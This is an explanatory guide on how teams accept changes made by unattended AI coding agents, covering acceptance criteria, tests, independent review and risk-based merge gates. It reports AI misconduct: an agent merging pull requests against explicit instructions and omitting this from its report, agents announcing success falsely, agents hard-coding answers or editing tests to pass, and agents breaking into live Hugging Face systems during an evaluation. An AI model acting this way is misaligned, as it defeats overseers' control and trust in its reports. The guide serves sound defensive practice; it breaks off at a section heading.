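# How to accept changes made by unattended AI agents: acceptance criteria, tests and independent review

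## What an unattended change is and what accepting it involves

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. When it works with no person watching or steering, the result is an unattended change. A person or an automated system must then decide whether the change goes into the software people use. Developers face this decision more and more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that 31% of developers reported using agents in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Most unattended changes are to code, but an agent with the right access can also alter a database, a configuration setting or an account with an outside service.

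### From the evening's task to the morning's release

Suppose the staff of an online shop export their orders to a spreadsheet every month, and the export crashes whenever an order has no delivery address, as happens with electronic gift cards. One evening a developer describes the fault to an agent, asks for a fix and goes home. A careful developer also writes down acceptance criteria before the work starts. These are the conditions a change must meet to be added to the code. Here they might be that the export finishes and that every order appears in it.

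The agent works on a branch, a separate line of development that does not change the shared version of the code. It reads the files, reproduces the crash, edits the export function and saves its edits as commits. Each commit records one exact state of the code, called a revision, and identifies it by a commit hash. The hash matters because a check applies only to the revision it was run on.

By seven the agent has finished. The difference between its branch and the shared version is called the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. A diff covers only the files in the repository (the project's store of code and its history). If the agent emptied a test database while investigating the crash, the diff won't show it. Any result not requested in the task is a side effect, whether or not it appears in the diff.

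The agent then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for checking before it joins the shared code. Tools differ in how they do this. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on one branch and opens one pull request per task, according to GitHub documentation cited in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). Opening a pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the code and runs its tests on every proposed change.

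The next step is review, in which a person or a model examines the diff. The review is independent if the reviewer did not write the change and does not rely on the author's account of it. Many projects also set a gate, a rule that blocks a merge on the platform until specified checks pass and the required approvals are given. GitHub itself enforces some of this for Copilot's cloud agent. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who asked for the work cannot approve it.

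Merging adds the change to the shared code, and releasing puts the merged code into running software. At the customer-service software company Intercom, the time between the two averages 12 minutes, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. If the change turns out to be faulty, the team can revert it, which means undoing it with a later change. Reverting restores the code but not any data the faulty version has already damaged.

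*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives an example from Bashi AI, a London startup whose agents did most of the development. A pull request of 922 changed lines passed its required check. A script then updated the branch with the latest shared code, which created a new revision, so the approval and a second passing check had to apply to that revision. The merge followed 0.7 minutes later. The platform's record includes the author's account, the approving account, the revision, the check result and the time, but not who made the decision.

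### Test result, verdict, review and approval

On the page of a pull request, several different things show up as much the same green mark.

| | Question it answers | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Did this revision behave as expected on this input? | An order without an address no longer crashes the export |
| Verifier's verdict | Does the change satisfy the rule built into this automated check? | The whole test suite passes |
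| Review | Is this the right change, and what else does it do? | A colleague looks at what now happens to those orders |
| Approval | Does someone with the authority to do so accept this revision? | The colleague presses "approve" |

A verifier is any automated check that returns a verdict on a change, such as a test suite, a type checker, a proof checker, or a model acting as judge. When a suite runs 400 tests, a rule that somebody chose turns the 400 results into one verdict. Manji points out, for example, that GitHub's branch protection accepts a required check that ended as "skipped".

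It is easy to treat a passing verdict as approval. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* opens by telling readers that they have probably approved an agent's change without realising it, because the tests passed and the code looked clean. An approval can also let through a problem that the review found. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

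Developers also use "approval" to mean granting permission mid-task, since many agents stop to ask before running a command or reading a file. Developers who review code carefully do not always check these requests carefully. Of the 105 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who said they carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. In unattended work, nobody is there to answer these requests.

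### What a person watching the work used to supply

Developers watching an agent most often step in because it has misunderstood them. When Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in, the leading answers were that the agent had misread the task or headed the wrong way (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls endlessly. Someone watching would notice this quickly, but an agent left to run overnight can finish the scrolling page, write tests for it and pass them all. The acceptance criteria therefore have to specify what the developer means before the agent starts, and a reviewer has to compare the change with the request as well as with the tests.

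People watching an agent also stop bad steps. Among the surveyed developers, 34% had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, and 35% because it was about to modify files it should not touch. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged agent sessions, the user asked for an edit to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In a more serious case from Bashi AI, an agent merged two pull requests despite explicit instructions to do research and take no action. The agent's report left out the merges, and the team learned of them from a routine query. When nobody is watching, the substitutes are limiting what the agent can do and searching for side effects afterwards.

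The third thing a watcher contributes is memory, which is easy to overlook because it takes no effort. Someone who sat through the session knows which fixes failed and why an odd-looking line is there. After an unattended run, that knowledge is in the session transcript, and Manji found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. Losing it affects reviewers. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and argue that a correct change can still be hard to review. Their respondents wanted a stated reason that fits the project, a bounded scope, evidence beyond CI and a named person to maintain the code after it is merged.

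Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 such episodes. In the 1,504 episodes whose outcome was clear from the conversation, the agent fixed the problem after the developer's objection 91.49% of the time and corrected itself 2.99% of the time. The first figure overstates how much correction came from people, because the data included an episode only if a developer objected, which excluded most mistakes that agents caught themselves.

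The same study's more worrying finding for unattended work is that agents misreported their own progress in 22.58% of episodes, typically by announcing success too early. A pull request description is this kind of report. Misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports and violated instructions made up a growing share of what remained. Tang and colleagues also found that the only harm in 90.50% of episodes was wasted effort and lost trust. They credit this partly to developers who dealt with errors as they happened, and doubt that this safeguard will extend to agents running in the background.

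### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a decision to accept a change that should have been refused. Suppose the shop's agent stops the crash by skipping every order that has no address. The export finishes, the existing tests pass and the change is accepted. From then on the monthly totals leave out all gift-card sales, and nobody finds out until the accountant compares the totals with the bank statements.

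A false rejection is the refusal of a change that should have been accepted. Suppose instead that the agent's fix is correct, but an unrelated test that depends on the date fails that night and the gate blocks the merge. The staff keep copying orders by hand, and a developer spends the morning finding out that nothing was wrong with the fix.

Accepting a bad change usually does more harm than refusing a good one, because the agent can resubmit a refused change, while an accepted bad change can keep adding wrong data. This depends on the change, since refusing a sound security fix leaves the vulnerability in place. Any gate can reach zero false acceptances by refusing everything, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

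Counting every unmerged change as bad overstates how often agents get things wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. *VeeReview* (2026) summarises another analysis, which sorted 306 unmerged agent fixes by reason. Inactivity was the most common reason, at 17.3%, while CI failure accounted for 6.9%. The remaining rejections are not all mistakes, since a project may close a good change that it no longer wants.

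### How many agent changes nobody reviews

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agent activity on GitHub. They recorded who had left review comments and sorted the human comments using text-matching rules that agreed with hand labels 96.5% of the time. For comparison, they used the repositories where both agents and people had opened pull requests.

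| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Any visible human part in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| By agents, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| By people, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% figure is the one that gets repeated, but it should be read with the other two rows. In the shared repositories, agents' work had no recorded review slightly less often than people's did, so much of the 61.4% seems to reflect which projects the agents worked in. The kind of review did differ. Among reviewed pull requests in those repositories, humans were the only commenters on 8.1% of the agents' and 25.2% of the people's. Instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, made up 25.9% of the human comments on agents' work and 1.6% of those on people's work. The human comments also include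 many that say "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A maintainer can read a diff without commenting, so the share of work with no recorded review is an upper limit on the share with no review.

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, used the same dataset to study who starts and who finishes a change. They kept the 29,585 pull requests that had been merged or closed, took the account behind the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged as the "approver", and labelled each account human or agent. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests. For OpenAI's Codex and for Claude Code, humans started at least 95.6%. Agent accounts carried out only 54 merges, 0.24% of the total. In 33 of these, a human had completed a review and a bot carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person may have set up the automatic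 merge in advance.

Of Copilot's pull requests, 90.3% went through a review stage, while 76.5% of Codex's went through without one. Chung and Hassan warn that project rules may explain part of that gap. In the 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool, the pattern for human-approved merges was reversed.

Chung and Hassan's result, which seems to show that people still control merges, relies on account names. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Codex and Claude Code submit pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them, so work that an agent did from start to finish can count as human-initiated. Merges can be miscounted in the same way. At Bashi AI, the technical lead's account made 317 merges over about three weeks, and an agent session issued the command for at least 262 of them. Chung and Hassan's rule would count all 317 as human. Figures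 from one three-person team can't be generalized to GitHub as a whole, but they show that a merge from a human account doesn't prove that a human decided to merge.

The AIDev pull requests date from before August 2025, and practice has changed since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12%, close to the steady 14% for pull requests written by people. The reviewer was often the person who had launched the agent. In the average project, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only human involved in 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether this counts as independent review depends on whether the agent is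 seen as an author or a tool. When the change was unattended, the launcher reads the code for the first time at review, but is also the person least likely to notice that the request itself was wrong.

A later count by Amplifying's tracker, however, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of merged agent pull requests in July and August 2026. Its sample was only 268, but the resulting margin of error, about six points either way, is far too small to explain the gap from the earlier 12%. Unless review habits reversed within six months, the two counts must cover different projects or use different definitions of a review.

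Some companies now deliberately leave out the human reviewer. Vercel, a web-hosting company, gives its share in the title of *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, and Intercom reports 19%. At both companies, an AI reviewer approves these changes instead.

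## Writing the acceptance criteria before the agent starts

Whoever approves a change, whether a colleague or an AI reviewer, needs acceptance criteria to check it against. Suppose the developer at the online shop didn't write any until the next morning, with the diff open. The agent's patch skips every order that has no address. The developer might then write "The export no longer crashes on orders without an address", which looks fair and which the patch meets. The patch fails the criterion "Every order appears in the export", but the developer would have been more likely to think of that one the evening before, while thinking about the accountant and before seeing any code.

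In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes how an agent can misread an ambiguous requirement, as with the endlessly scrolling page, and how the mistake can get past the build, the tests and the reviewer. Pandey's team at Salesforce therefore began to require a written specification before any code. It had to cover the expected behaviour, the measures of success, the assumptions, the open questions and the conditions that would count as failure.

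At first the agents sent nearly every open question to an engineer, including whether a component already existed and which command ran the tests. The team then separated lookups, which the agent can answer from the code or its history, from judgments, which searching can't settle. In one trial the agents had to build a control for removing the link between a field and its data source. The only question that reached a person was whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part. The team chose to clear everything, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft, so the workflow corrected the criteria and tests before coding continued.

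Pandey reports on two pieces of work at one company, with nothing to compare them against, so the account doesn't show how many faults the method prevents. But the distinction is useful for overnight work. Before leaving, a developer can ask the agent to read the repository and list its questions, then answer the ones that need judgment.

### The kinds of criterion

A criterion is checkable if two people with the same diff and the same test results would agree on whether the change meets it. "Make the export more robust" is not checkable. The wordings below are for the shop's gift-card fix.

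| Kind | Checkable wording | What decides it | Blocks the merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Given 20 test orders, 3 of them without an address, the export finishes with 20 rows | Program | Yes |
| Unchanged behaviour | For 12 past months without gift cards, the new file is identical to the old one | Program | Yes |
| Files and systems | The diff touches only the export folder, and the agent uses only a disposable copy of the database | Program for files, access limits for systems | Yes |
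| New tests | At least one new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | Program, plus a look at why it failed | Yes |
| Security | Only logged-in staff can download the export | Program in part, reviewer for the rest | Yes |
| Readability and conventions | The formatter reports nothing, and the code reuses the project's address function | Program for the first, reviewer for the second | First yes, second usually no |
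| Evidence | The pull request links each criterion to a test or a line of code | Program for presence, reviewer for truth | Yes, if missing |
| Ease of undoing | Reverting one commit restores the old export, and the change deletes no stored data | Program for code, reviewer for data | Yes, if the change touches data |

Behaviour that should stay the same is easy to leave out of the criteria, because people who ask for a fix rarely think to list everything that already works. The developer doesn't need such a list if they run the old code on sample data before the agent starts and keep the output files for comparison.

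A program can compare the changed files with a list of allowed ones. The diff doesn't cover systems such as the live database, so it is better to prevent damage to them by withholding access, such as the database password, than to check for it afterwards.

A new test that passes on the old code doesn't test the fix. Failing on the old code isn't enough, though, because a test that calls a function found only in the new code will fail on the old code whatever that function does. Pandey's team therefore confirmed that each test failed for the expected reason. This criterion doesn't apply to a change that only tidies the code, because the code's behaviour should stay the same.

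Security criteria usually state that something never happens, which no set of tests can fully verify. The developer can test part of such a criterion, for instance by trying to download the export without logging in. For the rest, a reviewer has to look for routes that nobody thought to test.

A formatter and a linter (a program that flags untidy or suspicious code) handle the mechanical part of readability. Someone who knows the project, or a model that has searched it, needs to check whether the agent has written a second address function when the project already had one.

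A reviewer should be able to trace each criterion to its evidence. Pandey's team used a table called a compliance matrix for this, because a passing test suite doesn't show whether every requirement has a test. In the table, a requirement with no test has a blank row. The test output should come from CI rather than the agent's summary, because Tang and colleagues found that agents often reported success too early.

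A criterion should block the merge if breaking it makes the change pointless or does harm that a later fix can't repair. Problems the agent can fix in a minute, such as formatting errors, are also worth blocking on. But each preference that becomes a blocker adds a chance of a false rejection.

### When the agent cannot meet the criteria

Suppose the shop's developer asks for every order to appear in the export and for the file to load in the accountant's program. During the night, the agent finds that the program rejects any row with an empty address, and some orders have no address. The agent can't meet both criteria honestly. It could enter "N/A" or invent an address, and both checks would pass, but the developer would want it to stop and report the conflict.

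Stopping without a finished change has to count as an acceptable result, because otherwise the agent has no honest way to end a task it can't complete. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested what happens when agents have an honest way to stop. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests that a correct solution could fail. A run counted as cheating if the agent typed in expected answers instead of computing them, or altered the test files.

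With no added measures, agents cheated in 23.6% of runs. A sentence in the prompt telling them not to cheat lowered the rate to 16.9%. A tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority lowered it to 15.0%, and a written policy that named the forbidden shortcuts lowered it to 9.7%. With both the tool and the policy, the rate was 5.3%, and six of the eight models did not cheat at all. The two that still cheated were both Google Gemini models, and one of them cheated more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with no added measures.

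Gomez found no sign that the tool and policy led agents to give up on work they could have done. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems without them and 52.5% with them, though the margin of error allows for a loss of about five percentage points. The agents' reports identified a real fault 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for concerns found by monitoring the agents' reasoning.

Nine problems is a small number, and Gomez calls the wider conclusion suggestive. The study also left out six models that rarely cheated to begin with, so 23.6% is not a typical rate for current models. The faults were in the tests, which is not quite the same as having conflicting criteria.

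Gomez recounts an internal security evaluation at OpenAI in which agents met tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the faults, they looked for workarounds and ended up breaking into live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own analysis lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident.

An agent that has permission to stop may not do so. Gomez cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which 13 models faced tasks they could not complete, and most stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. An overnight run therefore also needs a time or cost limit. The agent's report can be short, but it should list the criteria the agent could not meet, what it tried, what it measured, and the question a person has to answer. The agent leaves its work on the branch and does not ask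 for a merge.

### FrontierCode's rubric

The most detailed published attempt to write down what makes a change acceptable is FrontierCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that older benchmarks only test whether code works, and that maintainers would often reject patches that score well on them. For FrontierCode, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

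The rubric covers whether the patch solves the problem, breaks anything else, passes the project's build and style checks, and stays within scope. It also covers whether the agent's tests capture the desired behaviour, and whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Programs check most of these criteria. For scope, they compare the changed files with lists of allowed and forbidden files and count the changed lines, and a language model sometimes checks whether an edit stays inside, say, one function. A language model also grades code quality. The rubric doesn't cover evidence or how easy the patch is to undo, presumably because benchmark patches never reach users.

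Maintainers mark each rubric item as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it earns 95 of 100 points, so good style can't make up for a broken function. A patch that passes every blocker scores the weighted share of the items it satisfies, such as 80% for earning 80 of 100 points.

A blocker can be a fault that doesn't affect the program's current behaviour. One task asked agents to send every warning in a program through a new logging function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. A user would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output could find the fault. The rubric still blocks this patch, because the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function writes.

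The agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines, and has to infer the rest. That suits a benchmark that measures how well models infer what maintainers want. But a developer who would refuse a patch for breaking a rule has no reason to make the agent infer that rule, and should state it in the acceptance criteria.

FrontierCode checks the tests an agent writes by running them on the original, unfixed code, and accepts them only if they fail there. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. To determine whether the patch works, FrontierCode uses the maintainers' own tests, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes as held out from the agent. Fixed tests can reject a good solution just because it uses a different function name, so for complex tasks a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the agent's patch before they run.

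Lu and colleagues looked for false verdicts in two ways. Before a task went into the benchmark, its author acted as a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a passing score with a wrong solution. The author then wrote a correct solution that differed from the standard one, to see whether it would fail the rubric. Each author also had to write four solutions of different quality, to confirm that the scores spread out as they should.

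Afterwards they analysed records of agents' runs on FrontierCode and other benchmarks and counted the false acceptances and false rejections. Their main result is an 81% reduction, which the announcement describes in one place as fewer false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". Both descriptions compare FrontierCode with other benchmarks, so the figure doesn't mean that 81% of its verdicts are right.

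Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, which draws tasks from 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria now concern thoroughness, meaning things the agent should work out without being told. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists nearby, the agent should fix both. At the shop, for example, the packing slip may also crash on a missing address. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and audits often found edge cases that the merged code missed. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole. So a team that copies its criteria from a past change it was happy with may also copy that change's faults.

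The July and September scores in the table come from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026). Both posts announce Cognition's own models, so the company is ranking its products on its own benchmark. The November scores come from Anthropic's launch comparison, as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

| Version and task set | Date (2026) | Scores | Source |
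|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 50 hardest tasks | 8 June | Claude Opus 4.8 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% | Lu and colleagues |
| 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | 8 June | Claude Opus 4.8 34.3% | Lu and colleagues |
| 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 8 July | Claude Opus 4.8 46.5%, GPT-5.5 43.0% | Pan and colleagues |
| 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 10 September | GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 50.9% | Cognition |
| 2.0 | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% | Cognition |
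| 2.0 | 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | Franzen |

Scores from different versions are not comparable. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on one version and 46.5% on the next. Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average in which blocked patches score zero and the others get partial marks, so it is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably somewhat higher. Up to about half of the attempts by this model, the best-scoring in the comparison, therefore had a fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge them.

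### Criteria for a slow invoice export

A company sells billing software, and its customers can download their invoices as a spreadsheet. For large accounts, the export takes so long that the server times out. A developer wants an agent to speed up the export overnight and leaves it these criteria. Failing any of them blocks the merge unless the criterion is marked otherwise.

1. **Speed.** For the test account with 50,000 invoices, the export finishes within 30 seconds in five runs out of five on the CI machine, and the file has 50,000 invoice rows. *CI decides.*
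2. **Unchanged output.** For every account in the existing test data, the new file matches the old one in rows, columns and order. Ignore the line that gives the time of the export. *CI decides.*
3. **Current data.** An invoice that a customer pays one minute before the export appears as paid. *CI decides.*
4. **Scope.** Edit only files in the export folder. Put new tests there in new files, and leave the existing tests alone. Use only the test database, which holds invented customers. *CI checks the files; the agent has no password for the live database.*
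5. **Dependencies.** Add no outside packages or services, and do not paste a package's code into the folder. *CI checks the package list; a reviewer checks for pasted code.*
6. **Customer data.** No customer ever sees another customer's data. When two customers export at the same moment, or one straight after the other, each file contains only its owner's invoices. *CI runs these cases; a reviewer who did not write the change traces every place where the new code fetches or stores invoices.*
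7. **New tests.** At least one new test fails on the old code because the export runs out of time, and passes on the new code. *CI decides; a reviewer reads the reason for the failure.*
8. **Readability.** The formatter and linter report nothing. A reviewer can explain from the code why the export is now faster. *CI decides the first; the second does not block.*
9. **Evidence.** The pull request gives the commit hash, links to the CI timings before and after, and a table that matches each criterion to its test. *CI checks that they are there; a reviewer checks that they are true.*
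10. **Undoing.** Reverting one commit restores the old export. Change no stored data and no database structure. *CI runs the revert; a reviewer checks the data.*
11. **Stopping.** If you cannot meet a blocking criterion, or two of them conflict, stop and report. A clear report is an acceptable result.

Several of these wordings come from imagining how a lazy programmer would meet the criteria, as FrontierCode does. An agent could reach 30 seconds by leaving out rows, so the first criterion counts them. It could also serve a file prepared the night before, which the third criterion rules out. The exception for the time of the export is needed because every new file would otherwise differ from the old one, and the gate would reject even a correct fix.

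The sixth criterion needs a reviewer as well as tests because of the word "ever". The tests cover two situations, and a patch that is fast and correct in both could still mix up two customers' invoices in a third.

The speed target could also conflict with the limits on what the agent may change. Suppose the export is slow because the database has no index on the customer number and has to search every invoice to find one customer's. The agent rewrites the export code and gets the time down to 48 seconds, then finds on the test database that an index would bring it down to 9. Adding the index means editing a file outside the export folder and changing the database structure, which the fourth and tenth criteria forbid. The agent should stop and report both timings and the change it would need. The developer should decide whether to add the index, because every other part of the product uses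 the same database.

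## Deciding which changes can go in without a person

A team that lets some changes in without a person needs to sort changes into risk classes by the damage a fault could do. That depends on what the change touches, how far the damage would spread and how easily someone could undo it. A small change can do more damage than a large one. Adding the index for the slow invoice export might take one line of code, but the database could lock the invoice table while it builds the index and freeze the product for every customer. Rewording 40 help pages changes far more lines but could hardly hurt anyone.

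| Change | What a fault could damage | How far it spreads | How to undo it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | A customer follows wrong advice | Readers of that page | Revert | Low |
| New invoice layout, switched on for staff only | The look of an invoice | Staff | Switch it off | Low |
| New column in the monthly sales report | Managers' figures | One department | Revert and run the report again | Medium |
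| Index on the invoice table | Access to the product | Every customer | Remove the index, but the outage has happened | High |
| Faster invoice export | Customers' private data | Anyone who exports | Revert the code, but nobody can recall a leaked invoice | High |

The class describes what happens if the change is wrong, not how likely it is to be wrong. A correct rewrite of the login code still belongs in the high class, because nobody knows it is correct until someone has checked.

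PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a finer scheme that gives each change two labels. The first is the kind of work, from documentation up to changes in database structure. The second rates, on a five-step scale, how far the change reaches and how hard it would be to undo. With ten kinds of work, this makes fifty groups. Changes in a group can skip review only after people have approved enough of the agent's earlier work in that group without asking for revisions. Anything that no policy covers goes to a person. In July 2026 the company, which sells software for handling outages, was still collecting evidence and was not yet using the labels to decide any merges.

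PagerDuty sorts each task twice. One model reads the request and the agent's plan before the work starts, and another reads the finished diff. This suits overnight work because a request that sounds harmless, such as "make the export faster", may lead the agent to write code that stores customers' invoices.

A team can partly choose how easy a change is to undo. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* gives a low label to a 3,000-line feature behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code off until someone turns it on. Staff try the feature first, then a few customers, then 10% of all customers. The paper gives a high label to a 12-line change to an index on a table of 50 million rows. But the low label is justified only if the flag covers all the new code, and Rootly's examples of faults in AI-written code include a flag that covers the normal path but not the error path.

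### Fixed rules on paths and size

The simplest way to sort changes is with a list of conditions. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists six used at Ona, which sells coding agents. A low-risk change has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch database migrations (scripts that alter a database's structure), infrastructure or CI settings, login or permission logic, audit logging or monitoring, or the files that define message formats between services. Authors can't classify their own changes. An AI agent applies the list and reviews the code, and a person still merges the change.

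Anyone can read such a list and predict its result, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, trained models to identify changes that had caused incidents at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky changes caught with the share of flags that are correct. A model given only the amount of change, such as lines added and deleted, scored 0.565. One given only the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions nest, scored 0.809. Removing the size measures from the full model barely changed its score, which was 0.846 with them and 0.848 without.

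A size limit is still useful. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at the backup company Rewind that refuses diffs above about 10,000 lines, because no reviewer, human or machine, can usefully take in that much at once. North keeps this limit separate from the risk grade. Intercom also refuses large changes, partly to push engineers towards small ones. An agent could get around a line limit by splitting one risky change into several pull requests, so a team that relies on such a limit should look at related requests together.

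Meta once had experts list sensitive paths that developers could not change during holiday freezes. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) report in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* that the list reflected the experts' perception of risk, needed constant updating and blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a sensitive file. Such lists also miss dangerous edits in places that seem harmless. Intercom's AI reviewer once objected to a one-line change in the product's wording. The engineers took the objection for a false alarm, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

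Whole categories of changes can also be misclassified. PagerDuty puts configuration changes towards the low-risk end of its scale, but Meta names them as another large source of its production incidents, after code.

A list can instead name the changes that are safe. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) describes a bot that approves a pull request only if every change in it is of a kind listed as harmless, such as a change to white space. This approves fewer changes, but any kind of change that nobody thought of goes to a person.

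### Named owners for sensitive files

On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file lists the people responsible for particular files and folders, and GitHub asks them to review any change there. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that requiring their approval is a separate, optional setting. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners* warns that without this setting, anyone with write access can approve a change. If a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. A line that lists a folder but no names leaves that folder without an owner.

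*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined how projects use the feature. Of the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, 675 had the file. The median file held two rules, and in 244 of the 645 valid files the only rule assigned the whole repository to the same owners. Such a rule doesn't sort changes, because it sends a spelling correction and a change to the login code to the same people.

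Owners also often take no part in reviewing or merging changes to their files. Lulla and colleagues examined one recent merged pull request that touched an owned file from each of 162 repositories. An owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in 42% of the repositories where ownership rules covered nearly everything and in 38% of those where they covered little. The study didn't record which projects required an owner's approval, so these figures don't show how often owners take part when their approval is required. Owners may not be experts in the code either, since 79% of the individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers.

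Review by named owners works better when a team reserves it for a few files. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two members of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent say that named owners read every change to the product's core themselves, while an AI reviewer alone handles many changes to the outer layers. The team began with human review of every change. Over more than six months, it dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching every issue in them. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds that pull request to the AI reviewer's test set.

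Even a strict owner rule protects only files that have an owner. If an agent edits an unowned file that the login code depends on, the login code's owner gets no notification.

### A model that reads the diff

A language model can take into account what a change does as well as where it is. It can detect that an edit to a sensitive file only adds a comment, or that a short edit elsewhere removes a permission check. Its weakness is false alarms. Kurup and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, without labelled examples, on the 2,980 Prime Video changes, of which 149 were risky. The model caught 118 of the risky changes (79%) and missed 31, but it flagged roughly 870 changes in total, so only 13.5% of its flags were right.

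A conventional statistical model, trained on measurements of the diff and on past incidents, caught about as many with roughly 127 flags. It needs a record of incidents that a small team won't have, and its results may look better than they should because the test mixed older and newer changes. Anthropic has released stronger models since Sonnet 4.5 that may do better.

Companies with a long incident history can choose what share of their changes to hold back. In the 2024 study by Abreu and colleagues, blocking the riskiest 5% of Meta's changes would have caught 18.7% of serious incidents, blocking 10% would have caught 27.9%, and blocking half would have caught 84.6%. A fine-tuned language model raised the first two figures by 40% and 52%, but the last by only 5%.

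Meta now combines all these methods. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. For most AI-written changes, fixed rules first exclude areas such as code that falls under financial reporting law. A risk score then removes the riskier of the remaining changes. Finally, a language model reads the change and can approve it only if every part is of a kind listed as safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

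The score threshold for skipping review depends on where the change comes from. Changes from standard agent tasks with clean records can skip review if they fall in the safer half of all changes, while changes written by people must by default be among the safest 5%. A task qualifies for the looser threshold after 60 days with no incidents and few reverts.

Changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should do better even if its review adds nothing. Meta also relaxed the threshold for some changes from the safest quarter to the safest half. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they don't give separate rates for before and after, so the effect of relaxing the threshold is unclear.

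### Vercel's classifier

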